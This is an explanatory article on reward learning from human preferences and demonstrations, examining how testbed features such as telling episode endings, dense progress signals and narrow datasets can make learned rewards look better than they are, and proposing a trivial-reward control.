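# Which environment properties make reward learning look easier than it is

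## How reward learning works and how it is usually tested

Reward learning is a set of machine-learning methods for training a program on a goal that nobody has written as a formula. The first stage infers what a person wants, either from the person's comparisons between behaviours or from examples of the task. The second stage trains a program to score well by this inferred standard, which is called the learned reward. Researchers mostly test these methods in Atari games, robot simulations, small grid puzzles and language tasks. Some of the success they report is due more to the test environment than to the learned reward.

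### Agents, policies and rewards

The second stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. A program called the agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state. If the description covers only part of the situation, it is called an observation. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which is now usually a neural network. The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. An episode is one run from a starting state until the environment stops and resets, for example because the player has lost the last life or reached a time limit.

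The reward is a number that the agent receives after each step, and the return is the total over an episode. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. Later rewards usually count for less. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard form, in which a reward *t* steps ahead has the weight γ^*t*, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.995, a typical setting for simulated robots, a reward 200 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

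Designers ordinarily write the reward function by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how this goes wrong. Success is hard to define in many tasks, and rewarding only success may give the agent too little to learn from, so designers add rewards for intermediate steps. The agent may then collect those rewards and never finish the task. Reward learning replaces the handwritten function with one fitted to human feedback, called the learned reward. In 2011, two groups independently introduced the version based on comparisons, as preference-based reinforcement learning. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) came later, and many researchers now also use it for corrections, ratings and other kinds of feedback.

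### Learning from comparisons

In preference learning a person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. Researchers usually turn these picks into a reward function with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise contests. Write R(A) for the sum of the learned rewards over all the steps of clip A, and R(B) for the same sum over clip B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is

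$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Suppose two clips of a one-legged robot last five steps each. The current learned reward is 0.6 per step in clip A and 0.4 in clip B, for totals of 3.0 and 2.0. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If the person picks A, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, and training adjusts the rewards only slightly. If the person picks B, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and training raises the rewards for what happens in B and lowers those for what happens in A. This adjustment is about 2.7 times as large as in the first case. After many such corrections, the function predicts most of the person's choices. Elo chess ratings work similarly, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

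The formula uses only the difference between the two totals. Adding 5 to the reward of every step in two five-step clips raises both totals by 25 and does not change the prediction. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot determine whether rewards are positive or negative overall. This ambiguity is harmless when all episodes have the same length, but it matters a good deal when episode lengths vary.

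The formula also implies that people almost never err when the gap is large, but labellers sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) allows for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05 and caps it at 95%.

Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can train a policy on a learned reward. Some newer methods skip the reward and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) presents this approach alongside the classical one.

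### Learning from demonstrations

Demonstration learning starts from recordings of an expert doing the task. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains a policy to choose the action the expert took in each recorded state. Errors compound because one slightly wrong action takes the agent to a state the expert never visited, where it has nothing to copy, and its next action is worse. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) measured how much this lowers performance on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Given four demonstrations of about 50 steps each, the cloned policy scored 51, against 3,571 for the expert and 14 for random actions. With 25 demonstrations, it scored 3,384.

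Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the expert's behaviour. The algorithm searches for a reward under which the expert does better than every other policy, and ordinary reinforcement learning then trains an agent on it. Since the reward concerns whole trajectories and not single actions, errors do not compound in the same way. The method takes a lot of computation because many versions must solve a full reinforcement-learning problem each time they adjust the reward. Many rewards can also explain the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes any behaviour optimal, including the expert's. Algorithms need some extra principle to choose among the candidates, and even then, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, demonstrations do not in general determine the reward.

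Ho and Ermon's own method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), avoids the search for a full explanation. It alternates between training a classifier and a policy, both neural networks. The classifier estimates the probability D that a state-action pair came from the policy rather than the expert. The policy then takes a reinforcement-learning step with log D as its cost, which favours actions that the classifier attributes to the expert. Training continues until the classifier can no longer distinguish the policy's pairs from the expert's. On Hopper, with the same four demonstrations, GAIL scored 3,614, slightly above the expert. On the larger simulated robots, it did at least 70% as well as the expert in almost every condition.

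Ho and Ermon trained those experts with ordinary reinforcement learning on each task's built-in scoring function, then graded the learners on the same function.

### The testbeds

A testbed is an environment, with its tasks and scoring, that researchers use to compare learning methods. Most work on reward learning uses testbeds from four families.

The Arcade Learning Environment runs games written for the Atari 2600 console. The agent sees small greyscale frames of the screen and presses the joystick's buttons, and the game's points serve as the reward. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) uses these games because they are varied, are hard enough to need neural networks, and have a well-specified score for grading.

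Some tests use simulated robots. MuJoCo is a physics simulator. In its standard tasks, a jointed figure (Hopper, the two-legged Walker, Half-Cheetah, the four-legged Ant or Humanoid) must move forward without falling. The agent receives numbers such as joint angles and speeds, 11 of them for Hopper and 376 for Humanoid. In Meta-World, a robot arm opens drawers and presses buttons. D4RL provides recorded data for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed dataset with no new interaction.

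In gridworlds and other toy problems, the agent moves between a few cells or abstract states, and a researcher can often compute the best policy exactly. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) is a set of such tasks, each meant to isolate one ability. In one, the agent starts in a corner of a five-by-five grid and earns reward for staying at the centre, but it observes 20 numbers of pure noise along with its two coordinates.

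In language tasks, the state is a prompt and the action is an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method as training a model to follow instructions, fitting a reward model to human preferences between answers, then optimising the language model against that reward model. The Bradley–Terry formula is the same as before, but with whole answers in place of clips (*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, 2025). Helpfulness has no built-in score like an Atari game's, so people or other models have to grade the answers. RLHF is now one of several stages in training language models, alongside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

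### The standard protocol

Freire and colleagues observe that researchers have historically evaluated reward learning on benchmarks made for reinforcement learning. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Take an existing task together with the scoring function its designers wrote, the true reward.
2. Hide that function from the agent.
3. Supply feedback instead, from people or from a synthetic labeller, a program that answers each preference question by looking up which clip has the higher true reward.
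4. Train a policy on the learned reward and grade it on the true one.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for learning rewards from preferences. Its main measure is the average return of the agent trained on preferences divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward. A value of 1 means the two agents earned the same average return. Lee and colleagues used synthetic labellers because they considered humans too slow for comparing many algorithms. They also considered a labeller who never errs unrealistic, so they included several kinds. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and another gives more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning. Both algorithms they tested often did poorly when labels could be wrong. They restricted the benchmark to tasks with frequent rewards and gave the agent the robot's joint readings directly, so that difficulties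 with exploration and vision would not affect the comparison.

Researchers still routinely use this protocol. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) generates its preference labels from a hidden task reward on a navigation task and on Meta-World. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses crowdsourced human labels but still evaluates its method by benchmark scores on Half-Cheetah, Walker, Hopper, maze navigation and robot-arm tasks.

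Synthetic labels give fairly similar results to human ones on such tasks. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two on seven datasets and reports average scores of 78.6 with synthetic labels and 75.5 with human ones. The largest gap was on one Walker dataset, where synthetic labels scored 108.1 and human labels 90.8, while human labels did slightly better on Hopper. The match is looser in Atari, where Ibarz and colleagues found human labels clearly worse in three of their nine games and better in one.

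The protocol produces a numerical score quickly and repeatably. Its weakness is that the first step requires a task with a known reward function, even though reward learning is meant for tasks whose reward nobody can write. The protocol also keeps whatever the benchmark's designers did to make the task learnable by ordinary reinforcement learning.

### The model case: Christiano and colleagues, 2017

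Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, followed this protocol with unusual care in the study that brought preference learning to modern neural networks. They trained the policy on the current learned reward and, at the same time, sent a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour to compare and updated the learned reward on all the answers so far. To choose the pairs, they fitted three copies of the reward network to different samples of the answers, then picked from many candidates the pairs on which the copies' predictions disagreed most.

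The labellers were mostly contractors who were given a one- or two-sentence description of each task. They took three to five seconds per comparison, so an experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. Their comparisons covered less than 1% of what the agent did.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also credited behaviour that usually leads to success. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, where they did significantly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. However, each human result comes from a single training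 run, and one author did the labelling for two of the eight tasks.

The seven Atari games were harder. Human labellers answered 5,500 comparisons per game, and in most games their labels gave results similar to or slightly worse than the same number of synthetic labels. The table compares training on synthetic labels with ordinary training. It also includes the scores that Ibarz and colleagues later tabulated for the 2017 agents and for their own agents, which learned rewards in much the same way but used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm.

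| Game | Synthetic labels against ordinary training (Christiano and colleagues) | 2017 score, 5,500 labels | 2018 score, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | equal or close | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Pong | equal or close | 20 | 19 |
| Seaquest | close in the end, but slower | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Qbert | close in the end, but slower | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Breakout | never equal | 20 | 100 |
| SpaceInvaders | never equal | not listed | not listed |
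| Enduro | little learning with either | 0 | 1,600 |

Human labels gave different results on two games. On Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. On Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on the true reward rarely overtook a car through random exploration, so it had little to learn from. People tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels performed better.

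These scores reflect the whole system, of which the learned reward is only one part. Between the last two columns, the Enduro score rises from 0 to 1,600 and the BeamRider score falls from 10,000 to 3,000. The two studies differ in the number of labels and in how they picked clips, but Ibarz and colleagues attribute the score differences to the change of algorithm.

Christiano and colleagues found that they had to ask for comparisons throughout training. When they collected all the labels at the start, the learned reward captured only part of the task. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. They also taught a few behaviours that had no score, such as a backflip by Hopper from 900 comparisons, and could judge the results only by eye.

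Christiano and colleagues list in their appendix the changes they made so that the environment would not reveal the task. In the usual versions of the robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which gives the agent information about the goal even if it never sees a reward. They replaced these endings with a penalty in the true reward, which the agent had to learn about. In the Atari games, they withheld the signals for a lost life and for the end of a game, so the agent experienced one continuous episode while the game reset in the background.

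The second change was to black out the on-screen score in all seven Atari games, along with the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. A network that learned to read the score could otherwise recover the true reward without understanding the game.

They also dropped the penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints, from the robots' true reward. This time they did so because a person watching a video cannot see torques, and so could not be expected to express preferences about them. This matched the grading to what the labellers could judge.

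These precautions can make a task noticeably harder. Ibarz and colleagues kept the first two in their Atari experiments, and their agents never learned to bring the submarine in Seaquest up for air. The researchers blame the missing episode boundaries, because without them running out of air brought only a small penalty, and staying down gave the agent extra time to shoot.

Many researchers have left the environments unchanged. Ho and Ermon, for example, list the stock versions of Hopper, Walker, CartPole and other tasks, and don't mention altering how episodes end. The maintainers of imitation, a widely available software library for learning from rewards and demonstrations, call evaluation in environments with informative endings potentially "deeply misleading". By default, their code blocks training GAIL or preference learning on episodes of varying length. They describe fixed-length episodes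 as common practice in reward-learning papers, though not universal. Where researchers take no such precautions, a good score may come from the learned reward, from information the environment itself supplied, or from both. This leaves open how much of the score would remain if the learned reward contained no information.

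## What a high score shows about the learned reward

When an agent trained on human comparisons plays a game well, researchers usually conclude that it learned a good reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this way of judging a reward the rollout method and traces it to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes it as common practice.

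The conclusion needs four premises, and researchers usually leave the last two unstated:

1. The agent never saw the true reward.
2. It scored well on the true reward.
3. The learned reward was its only source of information about the goal.
4. A learned reward that misrepresented the goal would have led to a low score.

We can conclude that the learned reward captured the goal only if all four premises hold. The standard protocol hides the true reward from the agent and measures the score, but it doesn't establish the other two premises. Christiano and colleagues stated that if some reward function generates a person's preferences, an agent that learns from those preferences ought to score highly on that function. To infer the reverse, that a high score means the learned reward is good, we have to rule out every other way to get the score.

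The environment can also supply the goal. Hiding the scoring function removes one number from the agent's input and leaves everything else. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that in many Atari games an agent that fails to make winning moves gets stuck or dies, so even agents driven purely by curiosity, which never receive the game's points, tend to score well. The third premise is false in such games, even though the agent never saw the true reward. Christiano and colleagues altered their games to make the premise true.

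The fourth premise can fail even when feedback is the agent's only source of information. Gleave and colleagues give an example with three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent learns a reward that puts C above B. The agent still goes to A and earns a perfect score. The mistake has no effect until A becomes unreachable, when the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. In their most extreme case, the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does. Every policy then earns the same expected return, so every learned reward looks perfect.

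### Four ways an environment can flatter a method

If an environment reveals the goal, as the Atari games do, the agent needs little or nothing from the learned reward and would score nearly as high without it.

The environment may instead be forgiving, so that a poor reward still produces a good policy. Suppose a robot has to reach a door at the right-hand end of a corridor, and the learned reward encodes only that right is better than left. This is enough for a perfect score in an empty corridor, but the same reward would send the robot down the stairs if there were a staircase halfway along.

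Feedback may also be unusually accurate and easy to collect. In that case the learned reward can be good, and a high score is evidence that it is. But the score doesn't show that the method would do as well on a task where people are slow to judge, disagree or can't tell which behaviour is better.

Finally, the test may never put the agent in situations where the learned reward is wrong. The error about B and C is an example.

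The properties that make reward learning look easy work in one or more of these ways:

| Property of the testbed | How it flatters the method | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Telling episode endings | reveal the goal | an agent that merely keeps the episode going, or merely ends it, may already be doing the task |
| Dense progress signals | forgive a poor reward; sometimes reveal the goal | any reward that rises with visible progress points the right way at each step |
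| Determinism | forgives a poor reward; makes feedback more accurate | the agent can repeat whatever worked once, and the outcome of a clip does not depend on luck |
| Short horizons | forgive a poor reward; make feedback more accurate | errors have few steps in which to add up, and a clip can show all the consequences of an action |
| Legible goals | make feedback cheap and correct | a judge can recognise success at a glance |
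| Narrow datasets | reveal the goal | the recorded behaviour is already close to what the user wants, so staying near it is enough |
| Unchanged test conditions | never test the reward where it is wrong | the policy meets only situations like those in which it learned |

A variant of the first effect occurs in language tasks. A pretrained model can produce many good answers before any reward learning, which helps explain why even random rewards sometimes improve its results.

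### Easy to optimise and easy to infer

Shah and colleagues note that designers often build reinforcement-learning benchmarks to be hard for reinforcement learning, which doesn't make them good tests of learning from people. A task is hard to optimise if an agent that has the true reward still struggles to find a good policy, whereas its reward is hard to infer if the available feedback leaves a lot of doubt about what that reward is.

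Two toy tasks by Freire and colleagues separate the difficulty of optimising a reward from the difficulty of inferring it. In one of them, Branching, the agent makes ten choices in a row with two options each, and only one of the 1,024 possible sequences earns any reward. This is hard to optimise because an agent exploring at random will almost always miss that sequence. The goal is easy to infer from an expert who walks the right path, and algorithms that learned from demonstrations tended to do well. Preference learning did worse, since the agent had to reach the goal by chance before a labeller could prefer it.

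InitShift, a small branching tree, is the reverse. The expert starts at the top and always goes to the best endpoint, which is in the right half. The learner starts in the left half and has a single choice, between an endpoint worth +1 and one worth −1. This choice is very easy to optimise, but demonstrations that never enter the left half contain no information about which endpoint is better. Algorithms that learned from them to reward particular actions did worse than random, because the action the expert always took is the wrong one in the left half. Preference learning succeeded easily because it could compare the two endpoints directly.

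A single score depends on both the quality of the learned reward and how well the reinforcement-learning algorithm optimises it. A low score may come from a good learned reward that the algorithm failed to optimise, which Gleave and colleagues call a false negative. Researchers can check for this by also training an agent on the true reward. If that agent fails too, the task is too hard to optimise, and the low score is little evidence about the learned reward. The standard testbeds mostly avoid this problem because researchers have spent years making them work. Christiano and colleagues, for example, used settings already known to suit ordinary reinforcement learning. Such settings remove one reason for failure, but a high score in them doesn't show how much the agent had to infer.

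### The trivial-reward control

A trivial reward is zero, another constant, or a random number at every step, so it contains no information about the goal. The trivial-reward control replaces the learned reward with a trivial one and keeps the agent, algorithm, settings and amount of experience the same. The trained agent's score on the true reward then comes from the environment, the data and the algorithm.

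Several groups have used versions of this control in offline reinforcement learning. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced the true rewards in standard datasets with zeros or with the dataset's average reward. In many cases performance hardly fell, and they chose the datasets where it fell substantially for their main experiments. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) recommend training on wrong rewards as a regular part of evaluation. Their wrong rewards include the true reward with its sign reversed, which is not trivial because it still contains all the information about the goal.

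The control gives a way to state how much of a score the learned reward accounts for:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{learned} - \text{best trivial}}{\text{true} - \text{best trivial}}$$

Each term is the average true return of an agent trained on that kind of reward. A share of 0 means the learned reward did no better than one with no information, and a share of 1 means it did as well as the true reward. The formula uses the best trivial reward because if any trivial reward reaches the score, the agent did not need a learned one.

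In an invented task, a simulated robot carries a tray across a room. An agent trained on the true reward scores 900 and one trained on the learned reward scores 850, so the usual measure, learned divided by true, gives 94%. Agents trained on zero, random and constant rewards score 200, 450 and 600. Subtracting the highest of these from the learned and true scores gives a share of (850 − 600)/(900 − 600), or 0.83. The learned reward therefore accounts for most of the 300 points that the environment alone did not supply.

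Suppose the designers add a rule that ends the episode when the robot drops the tray. The robot now collects more of the constant reward by holding on, and that agent's score rises to 840. If the other scores stay the same, the usual measure is still 94%, but the share falls to (850 − 840)/(900 − 840), or 0.17.

If the constant reward scores 900, the denominator is zero and the share is undefined. If it scores 920, the formula gives −70/−20, or 3.5, even though the learned reward did worse than the constant. In either case, we can't judge the quality of the learned reward from its score on this testbed, however high.

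The share is also unreliable when the denominator is small. Shin and colleagues tested five ways of choosing which clips to compare, scoring the results on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an agent trained on the true reward gets 100. On a maze task, the best trivial reward scores about −11 and the best learned reward 86, for a share of 0.88. On a medium-quality Half-Cheetah dataset, the best trivial reward already scores 97.5. The five learned rewards all appear to succeed, scoring from 94.4 to 103.0, but their shares range from −1.2 to 2.2. Each score averages only three training runs, so differences of this size could easily be noise.

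A share above 1 can be correct, because a learned reward can be easier to optimise than the true one. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a robot arm has to press a button behind a wall. An agent trained on a reward learned from 1,000 comparisons succeeded 81% of the time, against 56% for an agent trained on the true reward.

The control is good at detecting an environment that reveals the goal, but it detects a forgiving environment only when even an uninformative reward works. For example, the learned reward that wrongly ranks C above B would get a share of 1 if an uninformative reward left the agent wandering. The control also doesn't show whether the labels were unrealistically accurate, or what the learned reward would do under other conditions.

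Comparing reward functions directly covers some of these gaps. Gleave and colleagues do this with EPIC, a measure that requires no policy training. It takes a broad sample of transitions, which may include some that are impossible in the training environment. It then removes certain differences between the rewards that cannot change which policy is best, and computes the correlation ρ between what remains. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. A small distance guarantees that the best policies for the two rewards earn similar returns, even if the environment's rules change, provided that the sample covers the transitions those policies make. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a related test of how closely the learned and true rewards agree in ranking a varied set of trajectories, because training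 policies on its long tasks would have taken too much computation. Both methods need the true reward, or a good stand-in, for comparison.

### Objections

Someone who only wants a working policy may not care where its score came from. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, accept this when the policy only has to work passably well in the exact environment where it trained, and the reward can then be thrown away. They argue, however, that this is policy learning with a reward function as an aid, and that people often want the reward itself, for example to train a more powerful agent later. Learned rewards sometimes fail when a new agent trains on them from scratch. Even someone who only wants the policy has a reason to train with a constant reward as a control. If that produces the same policy, the labelling was unnecessary, and the method's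 success is no reason to expect it to work on a task without the hint.

A hint in the testbed may also exist in the real task, in which case removing it makes the test less realistic. Li and colleagues note that recordings of robots and medical treatment often come from qualified people, and that someone usually steps in before a disaster. An algorithm that stays close to such data behaves sensibly for reasons unrelated to its reward. They suggest collecting data with this in mind, but caution that the bias in real data may also run against what the user wants. Shah and colleagues' Minecraft competition allowed almost any method but barred entrants from extracting extra information from the simulator, because the real world has no equivalent. Whether a real application would offer the same information seems the right test for a hint too. If it would, a method may fairly rely on the hint,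 but the resulting performance still isn't evidence that the learned reward is good.

The most technical objection is that the control depends on the training algorithm. Li and colleagues tried five algorithms with wrong rewards, and on one Walker dataset two of them generally learned good policies while a third almost completely failed. The share therefore describes a testbed and an algorithm together, and a low trivial score with one algorithm does not show that the score would be low with others. At a minimum, all the agents in the formula must use the same algorithm. Implementation details matter too. Freire and colleagues found that two implementations of GAIL tended to prolong episodes and a third tended to end them early. The choice of constant can have the same effect, because +1 per step rewards an agent for keeping the episode going and −1 per step rewards it for stopping. A fair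 control therefore needs both signs where episodes vary in length.

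## Episode endings that reveal the goal

In CartPole, a simple teaching task, the agent moves a cart left and right to balance a pole, and the episode ends when the pole falls. Suppose the agent receives a reward of +1 at every step, whatever it does. An episode of *T* steps then has the return

$$1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} = \frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

With a reward of +1 at every step and γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 39.5 if the pole falls and ends the episode after 50 steps, and almost 100 if it stays up for 1,000. The agent therefore learns to balance the pole even though the reward contains no information about the pole. If the reward is −1 at every step, the returns become −39.5 and almost −100, and the agent learns to drop the pole as quickly as it can.

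In MountainCar, the episode ends when a weak car reaches the top of a hill. A reward of −1 per step therefore trains the agent to climb, while +1 per step trains it to stay in the valley. According to the imitation library's maintainers, an algorithm can solve either task by learning only the sign of the reward. The rest of the information about the goal comes from the termination condition, which a designer chose by hand.

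A positive reward produces survival bias, a tendency to prolong the episode, and a negative one produces termination bias, a tendency to cut it short. Even if the reward varies, stopping always forfeits some reward as long as every state's reward is positive. Large differences in reward between states can outweigh this incentive to continue.

### The hidden zero

Both biases depend on a convention about what happens after an episode ends. In the standard theory, a finished episode continues forever in an absorbing state, where every action leads back to the same state and the reward is always zero. Many programs have no such state and instead stop adding up rewards when the episode ends, which has the same effect.

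The implicit zero reward after an episode ends does no harm when the reward is handwritten, because the designer can set the other rewards with it in mind. But comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the overall level of a learned reward. Adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves those comparisons unchanged, but it can turn an agent that ends episodes early into one that never ends them. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the hidden zero as a common implementation mistake. The absorbing state's reward should generally be low in tasks where the goal is to stay alive and high in tasks where the goal is to finish quickly.

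*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) explains how the convention biases GAIL. If *p* is the classifier's estimated probability that a step came from the expert (1 − D in the earlier notation), GAIL's reward is −ln(1 − *p*), which is never negative.

Their example has two ordinary states, 1 and 2, and a goal that ends the episode. From state 1 the agent can only move to state 2, and from state 2 it can go to the goal or back to state 1. The expert goes 1 → 2 → goal. Consider an agent that turns back once and goes 1 → 2 → 1 → 2 → goal. For each kind of step, the best possible classifier sets *p* to the expert's frequency divided by the sum of the two frequencies:

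| Step | Frequency, expert | Frequency, looping agent | *p* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 → goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | ln 3 ≈ 1.099 |

Let *a* be the reward for 1 → 2 and *g* the reward for 2 → goal. The expert's return is *a* + γ*g*, and the looping agent's is *a* + 0 + γ²*a* + γ³*g*. The loop therefore earns less than the expert's path only if

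$$\gamma^2 a + \gamma^3 g < \gamma g, \quad\text{that is,}\quad a < \frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma}\, g$$

At γ = 0.99 the fraction is 0.0201, so *a* would have to be below 0.022, but it is 0.693, about 31 times too large. The looping agent earns 2.44 and the expert 1.78. (Kostrikov and colleagues print the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, apparently using base-10 logarithms, but this does not affect the comparison.) With these rewards, the expert's path wins only if γ is below about 0.73, where a reward ten steps away keeps less than 5% of its weight. Training the classifier further cannot fix this, because the reward for turning back can fall to zero but never below it.

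Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derive a similar limit for expert paths of any length. They assume that all expert-like steps earn the same positive reward and all other steps earn nothing. An agent that goes back and forth forever just short of the goal then earns a higher return than the expert whenever γ is above 0.618.

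### A third of the expert's score without demonstrations

In Hopper, survival bias helps. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the classifier's output at *p* = 0.5, so the agent received a reward of ln 2 at every step and learned nothing from demonstrations. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than behavioural cloning.

The 1,000 comes from the scoring rule. In Gymnasium's *Hopper*, the current standard version of the task, the robot gets one point for each step it stays upright, gains points for forward speed, and loses at most 0.003 points per step for effort. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a robot that stays upright for a full episode without going anywhere scores between 997 and 1,000. The agent had therefore probably learned little beyond how to avoid falling.

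If training with a constant reward yields a score of 1,000, a method that scores 1,000 has a share of 0 under the trivial-reward control. A score of 3,000 can't come from survival alone, because the other 2,000 points require moving forward.

### One algorithm with opposite biases

GAIL can also use ln *p* as its reward. Both formulas increase with *p*, so both give higher rewards to steps that look more like the expert's, but ln *p* is never positive.

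Freire and colleagues built a pair of tasks to expose the effect of episode endings. In both, the agent can move between two states until a limit of ten steps, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every state is worth +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the best policy is to keep the episode going in EarlyTerm+ and end it early in EarlyTerm−. They trained each algorithm 15 times on demonstrations from an optimal expert. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. A third implementation did the reverse. A researcher who tested only on EarlyTerm+ would have ranked the first two far above the third, although none of them had learned when to end the episode.

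Preference learning gave erratic results on both tasks, ranging from random to expert level. The implementation compared clips of equal length, and every state in a task has the same reward, so every comparison was a tie. The agent therefore learned nothing from the labels and kept the random reward its network started with. Some runs reached expert level because that reward happened to have the right sign.

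The same bias affects comparisons on larger tasks. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) compares several reward formulas on tasks with episodes of varying length. When the absorbing state that follows an episode's end had an implicit reward of zero, −ln(1 − *p*) did much better than the alternatives, which the paper attributes largely to reward bias rather than imitation. This advantage disappeared when the absorbing state's reward was learned. A formula that can give positive or negative rewards then did best with demonstrations from a trained agent, while −ln(1 − *p*) did best with human demonstrations.

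### When an episode can end in several ways

Every early ending is a failure in CartPole and a success in MountainCar. Jena and colleagues also tested gridworlds where an episode can end early in either success or failure. GoToDoor has four doors, and opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as a success. In RedBlueDoors the agent has to open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one is open. In DistShift the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or lava. For comparison, they included Empty, where the agent walks to a goal square, and DoorKey, where it first has to fetch a key and unlock a door. Both of these tasks end early only on success.

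Success rates in the table are percentages. The neutral reward is ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when *p* is below one half.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive, −ln(1 − *p*) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant, +0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always negative, ln *p* | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
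| Constant, −0.69 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Neutral | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

Agents with positive rewards almost never finished, and their episodes ran to the time limit. On Empty, an agent given a constant negative reward got a perfect score, so success there is not evidence that a method learned anything from its demonstrations. The same constant reward also led the agent to the goal in 65% of DistShift episodes. On GoToDoor, the agent headed for the nearest door, which is red about a quarter of the time. Its success rate was 25% in the training curves and 38% in the final test.

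RedBlueDoors is a better test because the quickest way to end the episode is to open the blue door first, which is the wrong move. The end of an episode therefore doesn't show whether the agent did the right thing, and the constant reward never succeeded.

### Learning a reward for the ending

Kostrikov and colleagues proposed representing the absorbing state explicitly and training the classifier on it like any other state. They add a number to the state that is 0 before the episode ends and 1 afterward. If the expert's episodes tend to end early and the agent's do not, the classifier learns to associate the absorbing state with the expert, so reaching it earns a reward. On a task where a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, GAIL with the positive reward failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected version learned quickly.

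The correction works poorly when episodes can end in several ways, because the absorbing state looks the same after the goal as after the lava. If the absorbing state's reward is *r* per step, its discounted total is γ*r*/(1 − γ), or 99*r* at γ = 0.99, which can outweigh a difference in reward at the last step before the end. Jena and colleagues give this as the reason for the 26% success rate on GoToDoor, which is about what an agent would get by opening doors at random. But they used their own version of the algorithm with a different training method, which may explain some of the shortfall.

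Some later methods compute the value of the absorbing state from the formula instead of estimating it by trial and error. Kostrikov and colleagues had found this much less stable, but *LS-IQ* (2023) uses it for a different family of algorithms. *RAPID* (2025) applies that method to drones, whose flights end at a goal or in a collision, and reports better stability and performance.

Episode endings can still reveal the goal when an algorithm learns a reward for the absorbing state. The maintainers of the imitation library object that this method only lets all algorithms exploit the termination signal equally well. This makes comparisons fairer, but a high score is still poor evidence that an algorithm would work without the signal.

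### Fixed-length episodes

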